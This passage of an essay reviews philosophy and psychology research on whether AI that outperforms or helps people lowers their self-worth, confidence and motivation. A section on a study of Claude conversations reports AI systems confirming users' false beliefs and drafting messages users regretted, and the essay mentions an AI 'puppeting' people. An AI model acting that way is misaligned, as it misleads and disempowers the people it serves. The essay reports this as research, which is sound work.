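The Vatican's concern about the word "intelligence" has a secular counterpart. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people belittle themselves when they call AI "superhuman". The word means human, but more so. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more deeply, and not because he can fly. Rockets can fly too, and nobody calls a cheetah a superhuman runner. Vallor believes that today's AI feels nothing and is aware of nothing, so calling it superhuman implies that feeling and awareness are not an important part of being human.

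At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. On his website, he defined such AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Bengio replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor accepts that the brain may carry out some kind of biological computation, but she was shocked that he seemed to think people were nothing more than machines for completing tasks. She says that anyone who plays with their child as though looking for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong.

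She makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By that standard, a grandfather who builds a den with his granddaughter has done nothing intelligent, because nobody would pay him for it.

If Vallor is right, much of the demoralisation would come from how people had learned to see themselves before machines overtook them. She traces this self-image to the industrial age, when employers encouraged workers to think of themselves as inefficient machines, and labour movements responded by appealing to standards such as dignity and justice. She also thinks AI could prompt a recovery. The philosopher Albert Borgmann observed in 1984 that people often notice the value of something when a technology has nearly replaced it. Microwave ovens, for example, helped revive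 interest in cooking properly. Vallor hopes AI will likewise help people notice the value of the parts of life that were never about efficiency.

Her complaint also applies to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is about performance. But a superintelligence would perform better than people at much of what she values, such as telling stories and comforting the bereaved. She could reply that a machine without feelings can only produce comforting words. That is a real difference, but a widow might still find the machine's words more helpful than her brother's, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have feelings. Describing AI differently also wouldn't restore a lost role. The woman whose family used to ring about their houseplants wouldn't get more calls if her nephew stopped describing his AI as superhuman.

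### Most people are not the best at anything

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that "it doesn't seem to bother them particularly much". He spends plenty of time swimming, playing video games and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value. He also tries to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and doesn't mind that other people are much faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want to accomplish something could still spend years on a very difficult project. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting and its rituals would be meaningless. They would have been wrong about our lives, and we may be making the same mistake about our descendants'.

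Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has an obvious interest in believing that people will be fine. That doesn't make him wrong, but his remark about what bothers people needs support from someone with less at stake. He isn't complacent about AI in general. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word warning about its dangers, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. In it he repeats that purpose doesn't depend on being the best. He writes that we "simply need to break the link" between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, but he admits that society might handle the change badly. "Simply" seems optimistic, given how many people define themselves by their jobs.

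In remarks to MIT students, *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Scott Aaronson imagines a superintelligence that meets everyone's material needs and makes all the scientific discoveries. He agrees that something would be lost, but asks what fraction of people are needed for such things now. He says most people already find meaning in family, community, art, music and food, so perhaps the rest, himself included, "should just get over ourselves". This is more persuasive coming from a scientist, who would himself be giving up a source of meaning.

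But scientists are only a small share of the people who are needed now. Aaronson himself mentions building and defending civilisation as well as advancing it. A bus driver has probably never discovered a scientific truth, but if she misses her shift, forty people will be late for work.

Amodei recognises part of this difficulty. People who aren't the best can still contribute today through comparative advantage, because the best worker can't do every job. A mediocre plumber has customers because the excellent one is busy. Amodei expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that this stops being true. Billions of people today are outdone by others, but rather few are needed by nobody, so the present is much better evidence about the effects of being outthought than about the effects of being redundant.

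In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) says that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many other people enjoy their coworkers' company but find the work itself tedious. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster. If AI did the work, these people could still have company, perhaps in a much improved version of village life. Chapman expects people's sources of meaning to change rather than disappear, as they do already. An event that once seemed hugely important to someone may matter little to her years later, when new things have come to matter instead.

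Chapman gives no figures for how many people find work meaningful, and even a tedious job may be meaningful. A man who hates stacking shelves may be proud that his wages feed his children. If AI worked as hoped, his children would eat whether or not he went to work. Dan Williams's worry about declining interdependence applies to villages too, since neighbours once needed one another to get the harvest in.

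Some people fear that a superintelligence that satisfied every desire would leave nothing to hope for. Chapman thinks this might be an improvement, because hoping for a better future stops people from noticing what is good about the present. Clinicians regard hopelessness as a mark of demoralisation, but someone absorbed in a card game with her friends can be hoping for very little without being in despair. Chapman's argument works only if people stop hoping because they are content, rather than because they can't think of anything worth doing.

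### Having worth and feeling it

The main objection to this view is that people could keep their worth but stop feeling it. Cancer doesn't reduce anyone's dignity, but some palliative patients still feel like a burden. Similarly, a man could be certain of his moral standing and his human rights and still be demoralised, with no idea why he should get up on Monday. Dignity may not give him much pride either, because everyone has it and, as Nozick noted, people take no pride in what everyone has.

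Kant saw how painful comparison with higher beings could be. In a 1755 book, he speculated that the planets farther from the Sun had more intelligent inhabitants. He thought that humans might feel jealous and ashamed of their low position when they considered the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn, but could cheer themselves up by thinking about the less intelligent inhabitants of Venus and Mercury. His later theory of dignity implies that none of these comparisons affects what a person is worth, though it doesn't imply that they would stop hurting.

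The optimist can answer that feelings depend partly on beliefs, and that people can change their beliefs about what makes them worthwhile. Kant was about forty when Rousseau changed his. Parents and schools could teach children that their worth has nothing to do with rankings. This seems likely to help, but it might come too late for adults who have spent decades valuing themselves for being good at their jobs. Hunter-gatherers' descendants had many generations to get used to life without hunting, whereas Amodei expects AI to compress a century of progress into a decade.

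Even so, the view is a strong answer to the claim that being outthought damages people's worth. A woman who decides that she matters less because a machine is cleverer is mistaken, though she may still be right to think less of her chess. People around her who are bad at chess and still cheerful can help her see the mistake.

This view only partly answers the claim that people suffer when they aren't needed. Friendship, music and food would survive, and many people might want nothing more. But dignity doesn't guarantee anyone a useful role. Kant had stopped thinking that cleverness made him better than other people, but he still wanted to be useful to them. In the note where he credited Rousseau, he wrote that he would consider himself more useless than a common labourer if he didn't believe his work could help establish the rights of humanity.

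Dignity strengthens the complaint about control. In 1793, Kant described a government that was kind to its subjects but treated them as children who couldn't judge what was good for them. He called it the greatest despotism imaginable. The drafters of the Universal Declaration likewise included a right to take part in the government of one's country.

Even the futures that optimists describe raise this problem. The superintelligence that Aaronson would accept "in a heartbeat" would resemble a single God and stop people from building a bad AI that could overthrow it. Amodei worries that an AI could end up "puppeting" people by watching everything they do and telling them what to do and say. They might have good lives, he writes, but without freedom or pride in what they had accomplished. People have reason to object to such an arrangement because their dignity includes a claim to run their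 own lives, even when a machine could run them better. They would have little reason to object if all that mattered about them were their skills and comforts.

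## Does being outperformed by a machine lower self-worth?

Someone who is sure that their worth doesn't depend on their cleverness may still feel smaller when a machine does their job better. The argument that being outthought damages self-worth depends on people comparing themselves with machines. Psychologists have begun to test whether they do, mostly by studying people who spent a few minutes on a task or imagined a situation.

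### Two theories and one translator

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want to know how good they are at things, and that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective test. He thought they do this less as the gap in ability widens. Someone who has just learned chess compares herself with other beginners and rarely with grandmasters.

In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, which he set out at length in 1988, people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Someone else's success threatens that opinion most when the other person is close to them and they care about the skill. A man who has never wanted to sing can enjoy his sister's success as a soprano, but it may hurt him if he is a struggling tenor. The tenor can protect his opinion of himself by seeing less of her, caring less about singing, or getting better at it.

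Suppose a translator works all day beside an AI that keeps improving. The two theories agree about the early stages and then diverge.

| The AI's translations are | Festinger | Tesser |
|---|---|---|
| a little worse than hers | She compares, and feels good | Little threat |
| a little better than hers | She compares, and it hurts | Some threat |
| far better than hers | She mostly stops comparing | The greatest threat |

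If Festinger is right, people's self-worth will suffer most in the years when machines are roughly their equals, and studies of present-day AI may overstate the effect of a superintelligence, whereas Tesser's theory implies that those studies understate it.

However, the theories conflict only if the AI counts as close to the translator. Tesser was thinking of people, for whom closeness can mean being nearby or being alike. The AI is nearer to her than any colleague because it works in the same document, but it is less like her because it has never had to qualify for a job or earn a living. If closeness means likeness, Tesser's model also predicts that she will be fine.

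Studies of how people compare themselves with each other give Tesser some support. In an experiment in *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness*, comparing themselves with someone who did better academically made people feel more threatened. *The associations between social comparison on social media* found that young adults had lower self-esteem and more depressive symptoms if they often compared themselves with people who were better off, and also if those people were much better off. This is harder to square with Festinger's view, on which the extreme cases should have been the easiest to ignore. But people who already dislike themselves may seek out such comparisons, and these comparisons were with other humans, so the finding may not apply to machines.

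### Being replaced by a robot

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked participants to imagine an employer replacing staff with either other people or robots. Some judged the case as outside observers, while others imagined that their own jobs were at risk. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred the employer to bring in other people, but only 40% preferred a human replacement when their own jobs were at stake. Observers also felt more anger, frustration and sadness about the robots, while people who imagined losing their own jobs felt worse about being replaced by a human.

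Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-threat, a threat to how people see themselves, which they found was lower when the replacement was a machine. A bookkeeper who loses her job to another bookkeeper learns that her employer thinks someone else does the work better. If she loses it to software, she can tell herself that no bookkeeper could have kept up. Self-threat matters less to observers, because their own abilities are not in question.

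Robots did worry people more in one respect, their economic future. Fuchs advises that teaching new skills to people who lose their jobs to robots is a higher priority than boosting their self-esteem (Technical University of Munich, 2019). The benevolent case assumes there is no economic threat, which leaves only the threat to self-image, and that was the milder of the two. This may be the most encouraging experimental result for optimists.

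Being replaced by a robot can still be humiliating, even when it is less humiliating than being replaced by a rival, and four in ten people preferred to be replaced by a human. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* describes the aim of retraining as teaching workers skills that are difficult to automate, but a superintelligence would leave few of those.

Other research also suggests that people don't treat machines as full rivals. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people feel less motivated, excited and pleased when they play against a computer than when they play against a human. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), an exercise study that gave some participants an AI partner whose steps were fictional, one of them had trouble believing they were competing with it because it "doesn't literally walk or run". The translator can't dismiss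 AI as easily, because it produces real translations that her clients can read.

### When people look down on the machine

Machines might threaten people's self-worth less than other people do because people don't compare themselves with machines, or because they do and believe they are better. Only the first reason would still protect anyone if machines became superintelligent.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) provides the best evidence for choosing between them. It reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people. In most of them, participants saw the same short piece of work but were told either that an AI had made it or that another survey participant had. One of these pieces was a poem actually written by Robert Frost. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better.

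| What participants saw | Confidence if "by an AI" | Confidence if "by a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 |

So believing that a machine had made something creative raised people's confidence, by between about a quarter and two-thirds of a standard deviation. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. The added confidence was not obviously deserved, because in another experiment, people who had seen an "AI" caption for a cartoon thought their own captions were funnier, but independent judges found no difference.

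The factual paragraph, which explained rain, is the most informative case. Participants thought AI was worse than people at jokes and stories but about as good at explaining rain, and there the advantage disappeared. If people simply didn't compare themselves with machines, their opinion of the machine's ability should have made no difference. They seem to have compared themselves with the AI and felt better because they had a low opinion of its ability.

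The quality of the work affected confidence even more than the label did. When Reich and Teeny showed people either a good or a bad caption, confidence was 2.71 after the good one and 4.11 after the bad one. That difference was more than three times as large as the effect of who had supposedly written the caption. Much of it reflects good judgement, since a funnier caption is harder to beat. But a superintelligence would always produce good captions, and the comfort of knowing that a machine wrote them looks small compared with the effect of their quality.

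### When the machine really is better

None of those participants had lost to an AI. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) arranged for people to be outdone at creative work. They asked 296 amateurs and 180 professionals from creative industries, such as game developers and graphic designers, to design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They also had an AI come up with its own game ideas and pass them to the same agent. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play the games.

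In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateur designers' games. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of professionals. Amateurs had predicted that their own games would be worth 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

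Some designers watched the AI at work and then designed another game. Their later games were better, and players rated them more creative and more polished. But the designers' pride in their games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 44th. They were also willing to pay a little less to have their games on a public website. Like Nozick's villager, they rated themselves lower even though their performance hadn't got worse.

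Both effects only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Conlon and Schwardmann tested several other outcomes at the same time. They found no significant effect on how much people enjoyed designing or on what they would pay to do it. So a designer may feel slightly less proud of a game after seeing a machine make a better one, but still want to make another. No group in the study watched a better human designer, so the results can't show whether one would have had the same effect.

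Yaar and Erel (2025), in *Who's Better?*, found a broader effect in a much duller task. Participants searched for symbols printed on cubes while a robot did a similar task next to them, and they never had to interact with it. Those who thought the robot was doing better than they were had lower self-esteem and self-efficacy than those beside an equal or worse robot, and they made more mistakes. This is surprising on Tesser's model, because few people take pride in finding symbols on cubes. It also weakens the hope that people will ignore machines as they ignore motorbikes. But the experiment didn't include a better human for comparison, and a robot that is slightly faster with cubes is still within the range where Festinger would expect people to compare themselves.

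Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, varied both whether the opponent was a person or an AI and whether it outperformed the participant. As Graf-Vlachy explains in HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), the 797 participants imagined that they had just finished a poker tournament, in which they had done either as well as their opponent or worse. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated. People were generally more willing to work with an AI than with a human, but they trusted an AI less if it had beaten them, and even thought it less competent.

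Graf-Vlachy attributes this to envy, self-doubt and the withdrawal from a superior rival that Tesser described. He may be right, but the reported effects are on trust and willingness to collaborate, so the self-doubt is his interpretation. People might also be wary of an opponent who is good at poker because the game rewards bluffing.

Outside the laboratory, the reaction is more mixed. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about losing future jobs to it, but they were also more motivated to learn to use it. Overall, they didn't think less of their profession. The survey can't show that comparison caused these attitudes. The findings on anxiety and motivation also depend on the job market, and in the benevolent case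 people would have no need to fear unemployment and less reason to train for a career.

### Falling back on what machines lack

People who lose a comparison can also change what they compare. The psychologists Santoro and Monin studied this with a list of 20 human attributes. Some, such as using language, seem to be shared with AI, while others, such as having a personality, seem distinctively human. In their main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships higher, which Santoro and Monin call the "AI effect".

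*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) explains this kind of response with social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to. When a group loses on one measure, its members can choose another, as supporters of a relegated football club do when they talk about its loyal fans. In a preliminary study, an AI's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. Cha and colleagues expected people to compensate by valuing other human qualities more. Nozick's remedy for envy is similar, but here a whole species gives more weight to what it does well.

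People can make this change for good reasons. Someone who reads about a brilliant machine and decides that kindness matters more than logic may be right, and Vallor would welcome the change. Other defences involve more self-deception. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that participants liked the same artwork less if they thought an AI had made it, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) describes competence denial, in which people who see AI's gains as humanity's losses refuse to admit that AI is good at something. In those studies, the response was stronger when the AI was superior.

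Such defences can also fail. In the game experiment, players paid no more for a human's game when they knew a human had designed it. As AI improves, it may also come to share more of the attributes people fall back on, a problem raised in an article about the AI effect for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

Reich and Teeny came close to testing this in two further experiments with 800 people each. They described the maker of a creative work as having more or less emotional depth, or as more or less authentic. People who read about a deeper or more authentic AI were less confident in their own creativity, and the description had the same effect when the maker was human. Overall, people still felt more confident after seeing an AI's work than after seeing a person's. But their low opinion of AI's creativity doesn't seem fixed, since a brief description of the AI changed how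 its work made them feel about their own abilities.

People might also think less of each other. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when AI systems showed social and emotional abilities, people saw them as having humanlike minds, and then judged real employees to be less human and treated them worse. The effect was weaker when the AI also had abilities that no human could have. If that holds more generally, a superintelligence that seems very strange might do less damage than one that seems like an exceptionally good colleague.

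Perhaps people would take pride in facts about themselves that no machine can acquire, such as having been born, having grown old with someone or being certain to die. Anders thought people would be ashamed of having been born, but here they would be proud of it. Machines couldn't threaten this pride, but it would support people's sense of worth as humans more than as individuals. Everyone has been born, and it takes no skill, so the translator would still need something to replace her pride in her work.

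### From a few minutes to a lifetime

Most of Reich and Teeny's experiments took participants between one and three minutes. The game designers in the first study typically spent 54 minutes on the whole study, including playing other people's games. Afterwards, all the participants could return to lives where they were better than any machine at many things. Someone who lived with a superintelligence might be outperformed several times a day for eighty years.

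The harm might fade with time. The designers' lost pride may have been partly disappointment, because they had expected to win, and people who keep losing to a machine eventually stop expecting to win. A child who grew up with a superintelligence would never have expected to beat it, and might compare her drawings with her friends' instead. The longest study of the subject, the WorkAI project, offers some support for this, although it concerns exhaustion rather than self-worth. It surveyed Finnish workers three times and found that those who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted, whereas frequent use of AI at work didn't seem to increase exhaustion. So the habit of comparing oneself with others may matter more than having AI around.

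There are equally good reasons to expect the harm to grow. Much of the comfort in these experiments came from the belief that machines are bad at creative work. That belief would be false of a superintelligence, and hard to maintain after years of reading its novels. Comparison can also spur people to improve, but *Social comparison threat and coping* notes that another person's success can discourage people when it looks unattainable. The game designers learned from the AI because its games were only moderately better than theirs. A superintelligence's best work might be so far beyond theirs that they could copy nothing from it.

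There is evidence that losing to a machine can briefly lower people's pride or confidence, even in skills they barely care about. It gives little reason to think that this turns into demoralisation, which would have to last and include a loss of purpose or hope. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out whether that happens.

A better experiment would randomly assign translators to work for a year with a much better AI, with a much better human colleague or alone. It would measure their confidence in translating, general self-esteem and Demoralization Scale scores, and repeat the measurements a year later. If Festinger is right, the translators working with the AI should recover as they stop comparing themselves with it. The experiment still wouldn't test the effect of a superintelligence's breadth, because a translator outperformed at work could still be the best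 in her family at something else, such as cooking.

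## Does being helped weaken confidence and effort?

A translator who works beside a much better AI can have it translate for her, and her client is delighted with the result. Even if she never compares her work with the AI's, she now does less translating. After a few years she may doubt that she could manage alone, or may no longer want to try.

### Where confidence comes from

Bandura thought that people get self-efficacy from four sources:

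- mastery experience, which means having succeeded at the task or something like it
- vicarious experience, which means seeing someone similar succeed
- persuasion by someone they trust
- their bodily and emotional state, since a man whose hands are shaking may conclude that he can't cope

Bandura considered mastery experience the strongest source of confidence because it is the most direct evidence of what a person can do. If a man is sure he can't fill in his tax return, an AI could calm him down and tell him he can. He could also watch the AI fill it in, though he would learn little about himself from something so unlike him. But if the AI fills it in for him every year, he never finds out whether he could have done it. Bandura also held that people gain less confidence from a success they credit to outside help, and that lasting confidence comes from overcoming difficulties.

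This is a better explanation of why confidence might never develop than of why it would disappear. An accountant who lets an AI do her tax return still remembers completing hundreds of returns, but her grandson has no such memories. Children who grew up with a superintelligence might mind being outperformed the least, but they would also have the fewest successes of their own.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people thrive when they feel competent, feel that their actions are their own (autonomy) and feel connected to others (relatedness). Meeting these needs supports intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) applies the theory to students who let AI plan, monitor and evaluate their work. They take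 less part in the work and feel less in control of it, so they may enjoy it less.

The theory doesn't imply that all help is harmful. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* argues that AI can make students feel more capable and self-directed by offering choices and immediate help, and cites reviews that found gains in motivation. Relatedness may be harder for an AI to provide. *From humans to AI* cites a study in which people's creative confidence rose when they worked with another person, but not significantly when they worked with AI.

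### Learned helplessness and a helper that never fails

The most pessimistic prediction comes from research on learned helplessness. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe their 1967 experiment with three groups of eight dogs. One group received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. The second received the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third received none. The next day, all the dogs could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed completely to escape, while dogs in the other groups jumped readily.

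Maier and Seligman concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. They defined control in terms of probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if some action changes how likely it is:

P(outcome, if it acts) ≠ P(outcome, if it doesn't act)

By this definition, a perfect helper can increase a person's control or abolish it. Suppose a man's boiler breaks on Monday and he wants a warm house by Friday. With some invented figures:

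| | Chance if he acts | Chance if he does nothing | Difference he makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Helper that waits until he asks | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| Helper that acts unasked | 100% | 100% | None |

The man with the third helper is warm whatever he does. On the original theory, this could make him passive even though nothing bad ever happens to him. Maier and Seligman predicted, for example, that animals given food regardless of what they did would later have trouble learning to get it for themselves.

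In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory of learned helplessness. Baratta, Seligman and Maier explain in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023) that prolonged shocks activate serotonin cells in the brainstem, which make an animal passive and fearful. Because this response is the default, the animal doesn't have to learn helplessness, but it does have to learn that it has control. When part of the prefrontal cortex detects that an action works, it quietens the brainstem cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still learned to stop the shocks by turning a wheel, but afterwards they behaved as if they had never had any control.

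On the revised theory, only prolonged adversity triggers helplessness, so the man with the third helper is in no immediate danger. His problem would come if he faced adversity later. Rats that had learned to stop shocks in adolescence could resist the effects of uncontrollable shocks eight weeks afterwards. Activating the same part of the cortex without shocks gave no such protection. Baratta and colleagues infer that someone who experiences only positive events may be unable to build this resistance. Even in the benevolent case, people would have to cope with some painful events, and a man who had never got himself out of trouble might be unable to cope when his wife left him.

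This is a lot to infer from rats, most of them male. Being able to stop the shocks did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit. The passivity that followed uncontrollable shocks also lasted only two or three days.

Neither version of the theory requires the action to be difficult. Turning a wheel is easy and counts as control, so asking an AI for help might count too. People who got everything by asking could then avoid helplessness but have hardly any mastery experience.

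### Boredom after the AI has gone

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using AI and work alone, in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, published in Scientific Reports in 2025. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone.

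People who used AI wrote more engaging posts, longer reports and warmer emails, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025). When they went on to work alone, the improvement didn't last, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. These are percentage changes in how people rated their feelings, which are hard to compare with results that other researchers give in standard deviations.

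Wu's team think the AI made people feel less in charge of their work and so less connected to it. That may be part of the explanation, but participants felt more in control once the AI had gone, which should have made them more motivated. However, *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* found more boredom among people who felt either very little control or a great deal, perhaps because those with a great deal had mastered the task and had nothing left to learn from it. A simpler explanation is contrast, as when writing an email without help feels slow just after ChatGPT has written one in seconds.

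If using AI makes unaided effort feel duller afterwards, this contrast could matter even in a future where nobody has to work without AI. Optimists expect people to fill their time with optional difficulties, such as baking or chess, and people might enjoy these less. Wu's experiments can't settle this, because they used tasks such as writing performance reviews, which few people do for pleasure.

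Creative work is closer to a hobby. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that people's intrinsic motivation averaged 4.08 for creative work done with AI and 4.93 for work done without it, a difference of half a standard deviation. Extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards such as money, fell by less than half as much. In this study the loss came from creating with AI, so a painter could avoid it by not using AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that people could be less satisfied when they had a passive role in the early stages of creative work. Strong writers may mind a passive role more than weak writers do.

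### Trials of persistence and learning

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured how often people gave up on problems in three experiments with 1,222 participants, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People worked through fraction or reading problems, either alone or with an AI that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

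| Last three problems | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in every experiment, by between 0.20 and 0.45 standard deviations. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying, so more weak students may have remained in that group. The second experiment fixed this flaw and found smaller effects.

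How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand.

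Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have just seen a problem solved in seconds may find their own effort more tiring, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The second explanation resembles Bandura's point about mastery. Participants may also have given up out of annoyance, since they had just lost a useful tool and would be paid whether they tried or not. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether anyone was still giving up more easily the next day.

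In another trial, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test they then took without it. A week later they were still 4 points ahead, though this lead fell just short of statistical significance. They also enjoyed the learning more. Students with AI broke the test rules more often, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for less than a quarter of the initial gain.

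Differences in how people used AI help reconcile the two trials. Most people in Liu's second experiment asked for answers, while the most common use in Contractor and Reyes's trial was asking for an explanation of a concept. The few students who had AI do the work wrote better essays that day, but not a week later when they had to write alone. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other studies and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so AI help does not always leave people less able.

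### Confidence can rise, fall or stay the same

The students who used AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial learned more than the others but rated their own knowledge about the same. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) found that students' confidence in their own ability rose whether they learned with AI support, ordinary worked examples or neither, with no significant difference between the groups. But the more confident students clearly got more answers right only in the group that had neither. People who have had help may therefore find it harder to judge how much they can do, even if the help didn't come from AI.

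Studies of people who use AI regularly are more worrying. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as their use of AI grew. The share who were confident they could solve difficult problems alone fell from 90% to 73%, while the share confident about simple problems dipped from 100% to 94%, then returned to 100%. This survey can't show that AI caused the fall, and some participants may just have become more realistic. In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a student on an introductory programming course said that without AI "I would probably fail the class". Another, who used AI only when stuck, said it still took away some of the sense of accomplishment. Students who had AI write their code described a more persistent loss.

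AI can also make people too sure of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became more confident in their own judgement after working with an AI that sounded confident, and remained so after they stopped using it. Overconfidence is the opposite of demoralisation, but it could make a later failure more of a shock.

### Handing over personal decisions

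In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what people ask AI to do in their own lives, a more personal subject than fractions or physics. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is watching him, tell him whether he is a good person, or write every message he sends to his girlfriend.

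Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

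Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they had come to believe something false. So people often like potentially harmful help at the time, and may never learn that it misled them.

A benevolent superintelligence would prevent much of this, because it wouldn't confirm a conspiracy theory or draft a message that its user would regret. It could still make people's judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues think that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering him, however good its intentions. (Whether he would also have a master is a separate question.)

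The study provides less evidence about confidence. A few users asked the AI what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. But many of the heaviest users had little support from other people, so their dependence could be a result of their troubles as much as a cause. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's confidence declined over months.

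### Losing skill, confidence or purpose

Losing a skill, losing confidence and losing purpose are different things. A man who has followed a satnav for ten years may forget how to read a map but still be sure he can reach his sister's house. His wife can still read a map well but no longer trusts herself to set off without the satnav. Neither has lost their purpose, because the point of the journey is to see his sister.

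These studies measured different losses, which discussions of AI help often treat as one. Liu and colleagues measured skill and persistence, Wu's team measured interest in a task, and the three-wave survey measured confidence. None of the studies measured whether people felt their lives had less purpose. The programming students described losing confidence and enjoyment, but they didn't say that AI had changed their values or sense of identity. So the studies provide some evidence that AI help could make people feel incapable, as demoralised people do, but almost none that it could make them lose purpose or hope.

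They are also less relevant to the benevolent case because they measure how people do, or expect to do, without AI. A superintelligence open to everyone would always be available. Few people feel incapable because they couldn't light a fire without matches, and people can likewise be justifiably confident that they will manage if all they need to do is ask for help.

But people have to do some things themselves, such as apologising to a friend, sitting with a dying father or deciding whether to marry. They get better at these mostly by doing them, often badly at first. Someone who had an AI write all her apologies might not know what to say when her friend turned up at the door. Help is therefore more likely to do harm in the personal matters that Sharma and colleagues studied than in arithmetic, but hardly any trials have tested how it affects people's confidence in those matters.

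### Help that makes people more capable

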